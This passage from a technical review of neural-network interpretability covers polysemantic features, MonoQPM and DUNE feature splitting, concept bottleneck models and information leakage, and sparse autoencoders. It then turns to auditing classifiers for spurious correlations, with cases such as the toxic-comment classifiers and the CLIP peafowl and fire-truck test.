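An image in the top 100 matters about ten times as much as an average one, so it makes sense to start with those images. But a label based on them leaves 98% of the effect unexplained. These measurements come from a network with a dense decision layer, and the shares could be different in a sparse layer, where a feature affects only a few classes.

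A feature can respond to quite different things at its highest activations and at lower ones. One unit in the last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Someone who saw only the nine photographs that activate it most would call it "snow" and have no reason to doubt that label. If the classifier used this feature to predict "husky", they would probably suspect a spurious correlation with snowy backgrounds, when the feature might be responding to the dog.

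People find the lower range of a unit's values hard to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their test on two networks, asking people to choose between less extreme photographs, starting with ones at the 99th percentile of a unit's values. Accuracy fell sharply when people were guided by real photographs, and nearly to chance when they were guided by synthetic images. The units that were easiest to interpret with the most extreme photographs did not reliably stay easy with less extreme ones.

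A better procedure is to sample photographs from several ranges of a feature's values, separately for each class that uses the feature. This takes longer but is still feasible with five features per class.

### Why one feature can have several meanings

The snow-and-dog unit is polysemantic. The usual explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has features. It does this by representing concepts as overlapping directions, where a direction is a pattern of values across several features.

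For example, a network with four features can store six concepts, one for each possible pair of features. Suppose a gull switches on features 1 and 2, and a car switches on features 1 and 3. Feature 1 fires for gulls, cars and one other concept, and no single feature identifies a gull. A dense decision layer can still recognise a gull by giving features 1 to 4 weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. A gull then scores 2, the concept that uses features 3 and 4 scores −2, and the other four concepts score 0.

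The drawback is that the concepts can interfere with each other. If a gull appears together with the concept on features 3 and 4, all four features are on and the gull's score is 0. This does little harm if the two rarely appear together.

Feature 1 may not look mixed to a reader. If gulls give it values between 6 and 9 and cars give it values between 4 and 7, the photographs with the highest values will all show gulls. Synthetic images sometimes help, because those made for polysemantic units often combine unrelated objects and textures (*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, 2025).

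A feature can also look mixed but have a single meaning that people have no word for. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines concepts in a way that doesn't require them to have a natural human description. A reader who sees gulls and cars among a feature's examples can't easily tell whether the network treats them as two things or as one unfamiliar thing.

### MonoQPM: splitting the features

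MonoQPM, by Norrenbrock and colleagues, tries to settle this by looking at the earlier layers. It starts from a finished QPM, the design in which each class simply adds up five features, and leaves the network unchanged. If two photographs activate a feature for different reasons, they should leave different traces on the way there. For each feature, the method goes through these steps:

1. Collect the training images that the QPM classifies correctly and whose classes use the feature.
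2. For each image, record what share of each channel in the earlier layers is above zero. The record stops partway through the network, because activity near the end reflects little beyond the image's class.
3. Compress the record to a single number that separates the classes as well as possible.
4. Fit one bell curve to these numbers, then two, three and so on, and keep the number of curves that best balances fit against complexity. Each curve counts as one concept.
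5. Assign each class to the concepts that its images belong to. With two concepts, a class joins any concept to which its images belong with an average probability of at least 25%.

In one feature of the bird classifier, this separated white seabirds from sparrows. The Parakeet Auklet, at 66% and 34%, joined both groups.

MonoQPM then changes the class scores without ever changing which class scores highest. When a mixed feature fires on a photograph of a car, the QPM adds the feature's value to the score of every class that uses it, including any gull classes. MonoQPM finds the highest-scoring class that uses the feature and keeps the contribution only for classes that share a concept with that class. If that class is a car, the gull classes lose the contribution.

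Checking such splits is difficult because nobody knows a feature's true meanings. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore built CUBCars, which combines the 200 bird classes with the 196 car classes. Birds and cars have little in common except colour, and the cars within a class vary in colour, so a feature used for both almost certainly has at least two meanings. Most features of a QPM trained on this mixture were used for both. The features for the Western Gull, for instance, also had meanings unrelated to the gull.

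Before splitting, an average of about 62% of the pairs of classes that shared a feature came from the same collection. After splitting, 100% of the pairs that shared a concept did, and the same was true for two other architectures. The method does not use information about which collection an image comes from, but it does use class labels in step 3, and birds and cars are very easy to separate. The result is good evidence that the features were mixed, but weaker evidence that the method can find subtler divisions.

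### Smaller prediction sets

Norrenbrock and colleagues test the splits on other data using conformal prediction sets. These are lists of possible classes that contain the right class at a chosen rate, and CHiQPM returns them too. If a mixed feature adds points to classes unrelated to the image, the sets should be larger than necessary. On ImageNet, at a rate of 88%, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as those of the QPM it came from.

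The table gives the average number of wrong classes in a set, taken over all possible rates:

| Data | Concepts per feature | Dense | QPM | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.58 | 2.05 | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| Cars | 2.38 | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.47 |
| CUBCars | 2.64 | 3.05 | 3.82 | 2.69 |
| ImageNet | 4.93 | 5.49 | 20.46 | 16.45 |

MonoQPM does slightly better than the dense network on the three smaller datasets but is still three times worse on ImageNet. These results use a type of set that is especially sensitive to small false scores on unlikely classes. With a simpler type, which includes every class whose probability is above a fixed threshold, the improvement on ImageNet is only 4%.

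Smaller sets do not prove that a feature had several meanings. Suppose a feature responds only to red eyes, and the method wrongly splits it into "gulls with red eyes" and "sparrows with red eyes". On a photograph of a gull, the sparrows would lose points and the set would shrink, even though the feature had only one meaning. A much simpler method, which splits each feature's classes in two by the similarity of their weights in the original dense layer, gets most of the benefit, with 17.03 wrong classes on ImageNet and 2.00 on birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that some of their splits are impossible to judge visually, because a feature might respond to the eyes of all its birds or to something different in each group.

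CUBCars is therefore the more convincing evidence that mixed features persist in a sparse layer. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that QPM's few binary weights rule out superposition, the usual explanation, in the final features, yet some of those features are still mixed. Training only requires a feature to be high for every class that uses it, so the feature can respond to one pattern or several. The classifier recognises a class by its five features together. A car that activates one of the Western Gull's features gives the gull about a fifth of its full score, which is rarely enough to cause an error, so training does little to prevent it. Limiting the number of features may even increase mixing, since MonoQPM generally found more concepts per feature when each feature had to serve more classes.

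A more practical weakness for debugging is that MonoQPM uses the class scores, not the image, to determine which meaning of a feature is present. If the QPM misclassifies a car as a gull, MonoQPM may report that the feature's gull meaning was active, which is what the person debugging needs to check. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest using the internal activations instead in future work. The method also did less well on a Swin Transformer, probably because step 2 relies on negative values being set to zero, which that network doesn't do.

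Sparse autoencoders are the better-known way to separate mixed features, but they don't always succeed either. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) found one autoencoder feature in an aircraft classifier that responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines.

### The computation below the layer

A decision layer receives one number per feature, and very different computations can produce the same number. Suppose a feature is 2a + 2b, where a responds to feathers and b to chrome. An image of a gull with a = 1 and b = 0 gives the feature a value of 2, as does an image of a car with a = 0 and b = 1. The feature therefore contributes the same amount to each class score for both images.

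*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses this to split units. The method takes the inputs that activate a unit most and calculates the contribution of each unit in the layer below by multiplying its value by its weight. It then groups inputs with similar contributions and divides the unit's incoming weights among several new units, one per group. The new units' values always sum to the original value. In the example, 2a and 2b would become separate units. Splitting a unit in the last layer of DINOv2 that responded to several unrelated kinds of image produced units with more coherent examples.

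Unlike MonoQPM, DUNE needs no class labels and leaves every output unchanged. But it starts from the strongest inputs, so it could miss a meaning that appears only at lower values, like the dogs in the snow unit. Bağcı and colleagues also look only one layer down, where the units are also unnamed, and a ResNet-50 has dozens of layers below that one.

A sparse decision layer can therefore show that the feature a reader has called "open water" determined the prediction for a photo of a gull in a car park, but not whether a puddle, a blue car or the grey sky activated that feature.

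## Giving the layer named or separated features

When readers can't tell what a network's features respond to, a designer can add a layer between the extractor and the decision layer and fit the sparse weights to its outputs. In a concept bottleneck model, these outputs are scores for named concepts, such as "yellow bill". A designer can instead use the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder and name them afterwards. Both methods make the list of features for a class easier to read, but also easier to believe, even if the scores contain information that the names don't describe.

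### Named concepts without human labels

The first concept bottleneck models needed people to label training images for every concept. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed that requirement. Their method converts a trained network in four steps:

1. Ask GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the most important features of each class, the things people most often see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Delete long phrases, near-synonyms, near-copies of class names, and concepts that seem to be missing from the training images.
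2. Run the training images through the network to get their features, and through CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to get a score for every concept.
3. Train a linear projection that turns the network's features into concept scores that rise and fall with CLIP's. Drop the concepts for which the match is poor.
4. Fit a decision layer to the concept scores with glm-saga, keeping 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

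For one concept, let qᵢ be the projected score of image i and pᵢ its CLIP score, both standardised over the training images. Step 3 maximises

similarity = Σᵢ qᵢ³pᵢ³ / √(Σᵢ qᵢ⁶ · Σᵢ pᵢ⁶)

Cubing turns a score of 3 into 27 and leaves a score of 1 unchanged, so the images that show the concept most clearly dominate the fit. Oikarinen and colleagues drop any concept whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45.

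The table compares the result with decision layers on the network's original features. Both sparse layers use 25 to 35 weights per class.

| Data | Original features, dense (%) | Original features, sparse (%) | Named concepts, sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| Birds | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
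| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

Named concepts lower accuracy by 2.4 to 5 points compared with the dense layer. They do worse than sparse original features on birds and ImageNet, where the network had already been trained on the same classes, and better on the other three datasets, where it had been trained on different data. This is probably because training shapes a network's features to separate the training classes, so for new classes, five or thirty of those features are less useful than combinations chosen for the task.

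The projection is dense, so each concept score is a weighted sum of all the network's features, and every class still depends on all of them. The list of concepts for a class is short because the unreadable weighting of features now happens within each concept score.

### Information leakage

Gulls and swans should both be labeled as having "white plumage", but the concept's score is a continuous number that might average 2.1 for gulls and 2.6 for swans. A decision layer can use this difference to tell the two birds apart. The explanation will then list white plumage as a reason for choosing swan over gull, which makes no sense because both birds are white.

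This is information leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the concept's score, C its true label and Y the class. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

The concept names can even be nonsense. Suppose a network has two features, f₁ and f₂, and its score for "gull" is 3f₁. Replace the features with two invented concepts, "spicy" = 2f₁ + f₂ and "loud" = f₁ − f₂. They add up to 3f₁, so a layer with a weight of 1 on each concept reproduces the original score exactly, but explains it in terms of "spicy" and "loud".

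Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. With d features and k concepts that are random mixtures of them, the best dense layer on the concepts reproduces a class score with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

as long as k is below d. Here w is the class's original weights and λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Once k reaches d, the error is zero. The Label-Free model for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts and 2,048 features, and a dense layer on that many random concepts could match the original network exactly. High accuracy from a dense layer is therefore no evidence that the concepts' names mean anything.

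### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models only at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the number of concepts used per class. To reach an NEC of exactly five, they take the nearest layer on glm-saga's path and delete its smallest weights. They reason that a few relevant concepts might reproduce a class score, but a few random mixtures can't.

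VLG-CBM gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects in an image from a text description. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and the detector looks for them in that class's training images. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of five.

| Data and network | Random concepts (%) | Label-Free (%) | VLG-CBM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
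| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |

With ResNet-50, the Label-Free model leads random concepts by 19 points at an NEC of five, but by only 6 points when averaged over six levels from 5 to 30. A comparison at a higher count would therefore make random concepts look nearly as good as the Label-Free model.

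Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a low NEC controls leakage. That is hard to reconcile with the bird results on ResNet-18, where random concepts beat the Label-Free model by 15 points. This network had already learned the bird species, so even random mixtures of its features probably separate them well. A low NEC seems to be a weaker safeguard against leakage when the feature extractor has learned the same classes.

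They also tested whether a reader can take the top few concepts in a longer list as the explanation. Keeping only the five concepts with the largest weights per class changed 49% of the Label-Free model's predictions on birds and 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, but VLG-CBM had only about five concepts per class to begin with.

### Bird pizza

VLG-CBM can leak information in a way that NEC does not detect. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced VLG-CBM's concepts for the bird data with random words, such as "bird pizza", and left the rest of the method unchanged. The classifier came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction.

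This happens because VLG-CBM runs its detector for each concept only on images of the class that concept belongs to. If "bird pizza" belongs to the Western Gull, all its positive examples are Western Gulls, and the model learns to detect Western Gulls under the label "bird pizza". When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector for every concept on every image, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts.

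This makes the 73.15% on ImageNet hard to interpret. It is slightly higher than the 72.7% of the SLDD-Model, which retrains the whole network, but some of it may come from concepts that are really class detectors.

Random words are a useful control because they need no expert labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then contain no information about the images, so a model that still classifies well must get its information some other way. The paper reports strong leakage in the Label-Free model, whose decision layer uses class information in the continuous scores.

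### Right class, wrong concepts

When expert labels exist, a designer can check the concepts directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares several models' concept scores with expert labels, using the same list of concepts for each model. One task was to spot a red pill among computer-generated shapes. The Label-Free model's class F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96. The AUC for its concepts was only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for a model that had learned from the expert labels. AUC is the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it. Random guessing normally gives 0.5, so 0.31 is strangely low and should be treated with caution, but the model did not need accurate concepts to find the pill.

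On birds, VLG-CBM's concepts were more accurate than the Label-Free model's (0.79 against 0.25), but its class score was lower (0.60 against 0.68), so choosing by class score would have meant choosing the worse concepts. *Clarity* (2026) found the same problem with plots of accuracy against sparsity, where methods could look competitive despite losing much of their concept precision.

One remedy is to turn each score into a yes or a no before it reaches the decision layer, as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. The gull and the swan would then both get a 1 for white plumage, and the difference between 2.1 and 2.6 would disappear. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs and found that continuous scores leak more than hard ones, but that hard models are often less accurate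 and more difficult to train.

A list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that restricting a classifier to the concept scores can lower its accuracy substantially. This is a fair argument for allowing leakage if the aim is accuracy. But leakage is a serious problem for debugging, because a classifier could rely on a hospital tag through a concept called "narrow joint space".

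### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A list of concepts contains only what somebody thought to include. A sparse autoencoder starts from the network's own features instead. Its encoder turns a feature vector a into a longer vector h, and its decoder tries to rebuild a from h:

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b_D

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the average over all examples of

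‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second applies the lasso's penalty to the entries of h, which keeps most of them at zero. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Training needs no class labels or concept names.

The network from the previous section, which stores six concepts in four features, shows how a dictionary can separate mixed features. A gull switches on features 1 and 2, and a car switches on features 1 and 3. Suppose the dictionary has one entry for each pair of features, which adds the two values, subtracts 1 and sets any negative result to zero. For a gull, the gull entry is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the car entry is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The other four entries are also zero, and the decoder can rebuild the gull's features from the one active entry. A decision layer needs four weights to recognise a gull from the original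 features, but only one from the dictionary entries. The interference remains, however. If a gull appears with the concept on features 3 and 4, all four features are on and all six entries are active.

To add a sparse decision layer, the designer standardises the entries of h and runs glm-saga on them as before. Most entries are zero for most images, so the lasso's bias against rarely active features could matter more than it did with the original features.

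*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared dictionary entries with human labels and found that they matched less well when the dictionary was too large or the autoencoder allowed too many active entries per image. With 1,024 entries, allowing 16 or 32 to be active gave the best balance.

### Bottlenecks built from autoencoder features

De Santis and colleagues combine the two approaches in their model, M-CBM. For ImageNet, they trained an autoencoder with 8,192 entries on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. About 39 entries were active per image, and the rebuilt features kept 97% of the network's accuracy. They discarded entries that almost never fired and had GPT-4.1 name each of the others from ten images that activated it and ten that didn't. Merging near-identical names left 2,648 concepts.

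The decision layer takes its inputs from a new concept layer rather than from the dictionary entries, because an entry's name is only a guess about what it does. GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images for each concept, and the concept layer learns to predict those labels from the network's features. glm-saga then fits the sparse decision layer. The labelling cost about $370 for ImageNet.

To compare models, De Santis and colleagues count contributing concepts (NCC). For one image and one class, this is the smallest number of concepts that supply 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs. If the contributions are 4, 3, −2, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10. The largest three add up to 9 and the largest four to 9.6, so the count is four. Unlike NEC, this allows a class to have a long list of concepts as long as each prediction uses few of them. That helps when a class is varied or when there are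 only a few classes. The table gives accuracy at an average count of five:

| Model | Birds (%) | Skin lesions (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| Label-Free | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| DN-CBM | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |
| VLG-CBM, all images searched | 69.12 | 64.55 | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |

(DN-CBM, which uses the entries of an autoencoder directly, works only with CLIP, so its results come from a different network.)

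M-CBM scores 71.2% on ImageNet at an NEC of five, while Norrenbrock and colleagues got 58% or 62% with five original features per class. The new concept layer therefore adds at least nine points without changing the extractor.

The random-word control limits what these figures show. On birds, M-CBM's real concepts beat random words with three to five contributing concepts, but were about equally accurate with ten or more. The Label-Free model has 25 to 35 weights per class, well into the range where names may make little difference to accuracy. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that random words score far above chance even in sparse layers.

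Label quality matters more on ImageNet than on birds. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on birds. They suggest that the smaller datasets may be more prone to leakage.

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) comes even closer to the accuracy of a dense classifier. Its model averages 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a dense layer on the same version of CLIP. But the model limits the number of concepts per image, not per class, so this isn't a result for a sparse decision layer. The method also uses a language model to filter out concepts that describe shortcuts, such as backgrounds. Someone looking for faults would want to keep those names, and deleting a name doesn't guarantee that the classifier stops using the information.

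Alshami and colleagues' comparison of models that discover their own concepts provides some independent support for autoencoder features. The models with sparse autoencoders tended to have concepts with fewer meanings and more consistent image regions.

### Comparisons with dense probes

The strongest evidence against autoencoder features comes from language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and fitted classifiers, or probes, to the internal activations of Gemma-2-9B. Each autoencoder probe used the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activations differed most between the two classes, with an absolute-value penalty on the weights, so it was close to a sparse decision layer for a single class. The competing probes used five standard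 methods on the original activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

For each task, they picked the probe with the best validation score, first from the standard methods alone and then with the autoencoder probes added. With plenty of data, an autoencoder probe won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also did not help when data were scarce or the classes unbalanced. In direct comparisons, autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression when labels were noisy, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example in language.

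Other studies had found an advantage for autoencoders. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 papers and traced part of the disagreement to the baselines. Some studies that favour autoencoders compare autoencoder features with a dense probe that reads only the last token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder probes that combine information from all tokens had a smaller advantage when the dense probe did so too. The studies also differ in their models, data and feature selection, so the baseline may not explain all of the disagreement.

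One reply is that accuracy was never the main reason to use a dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a dictionary can reveal features nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe needs someone to choose its target in advance. In a small example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a probe for the phrase "living room" used eight dictionary entries, and a language model ranked the one for scientific equipment as the least relevant. Keeping only the most relevant entry improved the probe on changed inputs. But when they used autoencoders to look for spurious correlations, simple methods without an autoencoder gave similar results.

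Another option is to train a network with sparse features from the start. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of CLIP with 55,296 features, fewer than 1% of which are active for a typical input. This version averaged 75.6% on six image classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for the dense version, but was about a point worse on ImageNet. Adding an autoencoder to an already trained CLIP model lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Sparse CLIP's approach requires training on billions of image-text pairs and can't explain a classifier that is already in use.

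### Different dictionaries from the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much dictionaries change with the random seed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% recurred across seeds. They recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to break up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

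*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* offers a partial defence, reporting that in its experiments the entries that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed for prediction. The unstable entries had little effect individually and responded mainly to rare surface details of the text. Groups of unstable entries also covered similar directions in each run, though the individual entries differed.

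This is reassuring for a reader who wants to know what drives most predictions, but less so for debugging, where the fault may be a rare surface detail such as a hospital tag. A designer can train a second autoencoder, refit the decision layer, and treat any entry without a counterpart as a lead that needs checking.

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability by using class labels during training. Its autoencoder learns the dictionary together with a table of which classes each entry serves, and an entry may serve several. The table can act as a sparse linear classifier. The labels could make the dictionary more consistent, but they also favor entries that act as class detectors, which was the problem with VLG-CBM's concepts.

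### Names that do not match

DN-CBM names each dictionary entry after the word whose CLIP representation is closest to it. In one example from De Santis and colleagues, DN-CBM correctly classified a skin lesion as melanoma, but the two concepts it listed were "magnesium" and "ted". Readers can tell that something is wrong with names like these, so a plausible but incorrect name is more dangerous.

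Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, found that naming an entry with the closest word works well for general concepts but fails for more specific ones. Their method also uses the relations between entries. If one entry is active almost only where a broader one is, the broader entry's name helps to name the narrower one.

M-CBM has a model label images for each concept name, but the learned concept can still differ considerably from what its name means, because the labels are imperfect. On the bird data, GPT-4.1's labels agreed with human labels 69% of the time when it was given 25 images at once, and 74% when it was given one at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels.

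Even an accurate name can mislead when an entry is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how a specialised entry can activate in place of a broader one on some inputs. An entry for "bird" might stay at zero on photographs of gulls because an entry for "gull" is active instead, so a zero doesn't prove that the network detected no bird.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a name as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. A few strongly activating examples are weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the name predicts which new examples will activate the entry, and stronger still if it does so for cases chosen to be difficult. For "hospital tag", these would include radiographs with other kinds of writing.

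### Which features to use

An audit of an existing classifier is safest when it starts from the original features, because then only the decision layer is new. If too many of those features have several meanings, a sparse autoencoder can help separate those meanings and suggest what to investigate. Any finding from the autoencoder still needs testing on the original classifier.

Named concepts are more useful when someone already has a specific question, such as whether a diagnosis depends on hospital tags. That concept must be on the list, and its scores must agree with correct labels on new images. The designer should also replace the names with random words and refit the layer at the same sparsity. If accuracy barely changes, the names are not a reliable guide to how the classifier works.

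## Finding spurious correlations and confirming them

Looking for spurious correlations with a sparse decision layer takes four steps:

1. List the features that carry weight for a class.
2. Describe the pattern that activates each feature.
3. Decide whether the pattern belongs to the class or merely tends to appear with it.
4. Add the pattern to some inputs, or remove it from others, and see whether the predictions change.

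The first three steps only give grounds for suspicion, because the reader may have misnamed a feature, or the feature may matter less than its weight suggests. The fourth step tests the classifier itself. If pasting water behind crows makes the classifier label them as gulls, it has a fault, whether or not the reader named the responsible feature correctly.

### Toxic comments

Wong and colleagues applied the procedure to two classifiers of toxic comments. Researchers already knew that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity, but measuring this bias had required comments labeled by group. The sparse layer made the bias visible without those labels. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for the features that detect toxicity. In the dense layer, such words made up only 7.5% of the word clouds for the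 ten most heavily weighted features, so a reader would have had much less reason to suspect the bias.

The second classifier, Debiased-BERT, was an attempt to remove this bias. Identity words no longer stood out among its toxicity features, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for the features that detect harmless comments. The classifier still seemed to rely on mentions of identity groups, but now as evidence that a comment was harmless.

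To confirm this, Wong and colleagues took toxic comments that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had labelled correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end of each. The classifier then labelled 74.4% of them non-toxic.

This is the most convincing case in the 2021 paper. Someone who checked only whether Debiased-BERT still penalised identity words would have found little wrong with it. But the case is weaker evidence that a sparse layer reveals shortcuts nobody suspects, because people already knew from Toxic-BERT's bias to look at identity words.

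### What the 74.4% leaves out

Wong and colleagues print three of the altered comments. Their toxicity scores fell from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45, where anything below 0.5 counts as non-toxic. The changes were small, and the comments were already close to the threshold. The largest change, 0.24 on the logit scale, would lower a score of 0.60 to 0.54, which still counts as toxic.

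For three-quarters of the comments to flip, either most of them started with probabilities near 0.5 or the word had a much larger effect on other comments. The first explanation is quite plausible for a sparse layer, because the penalty shrinks the weights, which pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. The average shift in the logit would have been more informative than the share of flips.

The experiment also has no control word. Adding any unrelated noun to the end of an insult might lower its score a little. If "geography" had flipped 60% of the comments, only about 14 points of the 74.4% would be attributable to religion. Repeating the test with neutral words of similar length and frequency would address this.

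*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, applies a control before it alters any text. For the "christianity" case, its screen would use only comments that are really toxic and compare two rates:

r_present = share labelled non-toxic among toxic comments that mention Christianity

r_absent = share labelled non-toxic among toxic comments that do not

A one-sided statistical test then checks whether the first rate is higher. Suppose the classifier misses 30 of 100 toxic comments that mention Christianity and 10 of 100 that don't. The difference is about 3.5 standard errors, so the word would go on to the next stage.

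The screen uses comments that people actually wrote, so it avoids unnatural examples such as an insult with a religion added. But toxic comments about Christianity may also differ from other toxic comments in length, topic or tone, any of which could explain the difference the screen finds. Changing one word at a time removes that problem, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### When a finding holds for the original network

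The results above are for Debiased-BERT with a new decision layer. Wong and colleagues also tested the original classifier on the altered comments, and it labelled 62.2% of them non-toxic. The sparse layer had therefore revealed a real fault in the original classifier, one that would have been hard to see in that classifier's own weights.

The 62.2% may include comments that the original model missed even before the change, because Wong and colleagues chose comments that the sparse version had labelled correctly. It therefore isn't quite a flip rate, but these earlier errors can't explain most of the result. The original was 91.61% accurate on the balanced test set, so even if all of its errors were toxic comments that it let through, it would have missed only about 17% of the toxic comments.

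Whether a finding carries over depends on the weights. The original and the sparse version share an extractor, so editing an input changes the features by the same amounts, Δf, in both. The class scores then change by

w_sparse · Δf and w_dense · Δf

The table gives invented numbers for a gull classifier and two edits, one that adds water to a photograph and one that adds cliffs. Both sets of weights apply to standardised features.

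| Feature | Sparse weight | Dense weight | Change from adding water | Change from adding cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Flat horizon | 0 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cliffs | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Gull score, sparse** | | | +0.5 | 0 |
| **Gull score, dense** | | | +0.06 | +0.4 |

Adding water raises the sparse layer's gull score by 0.5 but hardly affects the original dense layer, where the horizon feature cancels most of the effect. A reader who concluded from the sparse layer that the dense layer relies on water would be wrong. The dense layer does rely on cliffs, but the sparse layer doesn't use them, so someone reading only the sparse layer wouldn't think to test them.

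Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that retraining only the last layer can greatly reduce how much an ImageNet classifier relies on backgrounds. Two classifiers with identical features can therefore differ in how much they rely on spurious correlations, which is what an audit is meant to check.

There is no particular reason to expect a sparse layer fitted to the original training data to drop a shortcut that works on those data, and the dense and five-feature layers did about equally badly on the bird photographs with planted backgrounds. Anyone who has made the altered inputs can check the original model by running them through it, which takes seconds. If its output doesn't change, the fault is confined to the sparse version and matters only if somebody plans to use that version.

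A finding from a linear layer can even hold for networks with different features. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, fit a dense linear layer on a model such as CLIP, which represents images and phrases in the same space. Each class's weights start out as the representation of the class's name and drift during training. The method then removes phrases related to any of the classes and ranks the rest by

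score = wₖ · c − minⱼ (wⱼ · c)

where c is the phrase's representation, wₖ holds the weights of the class in question, and the minimum runs over all classes. A phrase ranks highly if it fits this class much better than the class it fits worst.

For the ImageNet class "fire truck", the method flagged firemen as a possible spurious cue. Păduraru and colleagues tested this on a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, generating 1,000 images for each text prompt. The model classified every image for "a photo of a peafowl" as a peafowl. When the prompt was "firemen and a peafowl", it classified 5.3% of the images as peafowl and 93.4% as fire trucks. They report that such correlations transfer to other models and persist when the whole network is fine-tuned.

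The drop is too large to dismiss, but the new prompt changes the whole image, so the peafowl may be smaller or partly hidden behind someone's legs. Testing pictures of gardeners with a peafowl would show how much of the drop is due to firemen in particular.

### Patterns that two classes share

Images are harder to audit than comments because their contents aren't written out in words. For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues paid crowd workers to do steps 2 and 3. They used a standard ResNet-50 with either its dense layer or a sparse one, and drew 1,000 pairs of classes for each. Both classes in a pair had to use the same feature, with a weight above 5% of the maximum.

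For each pair, annotators saw six photographs with their class names: the three from each class that activated the shared feature most strongly. One task paired marimbas with ice lollies. The annotators answered these questions:

- Do the six images share a prominent pattern?
- How confident are you, from 0 to 3?
- What is the pattern, in a few words?
- For each of the two classes, is the pattern part of the object or part of its surroundings?

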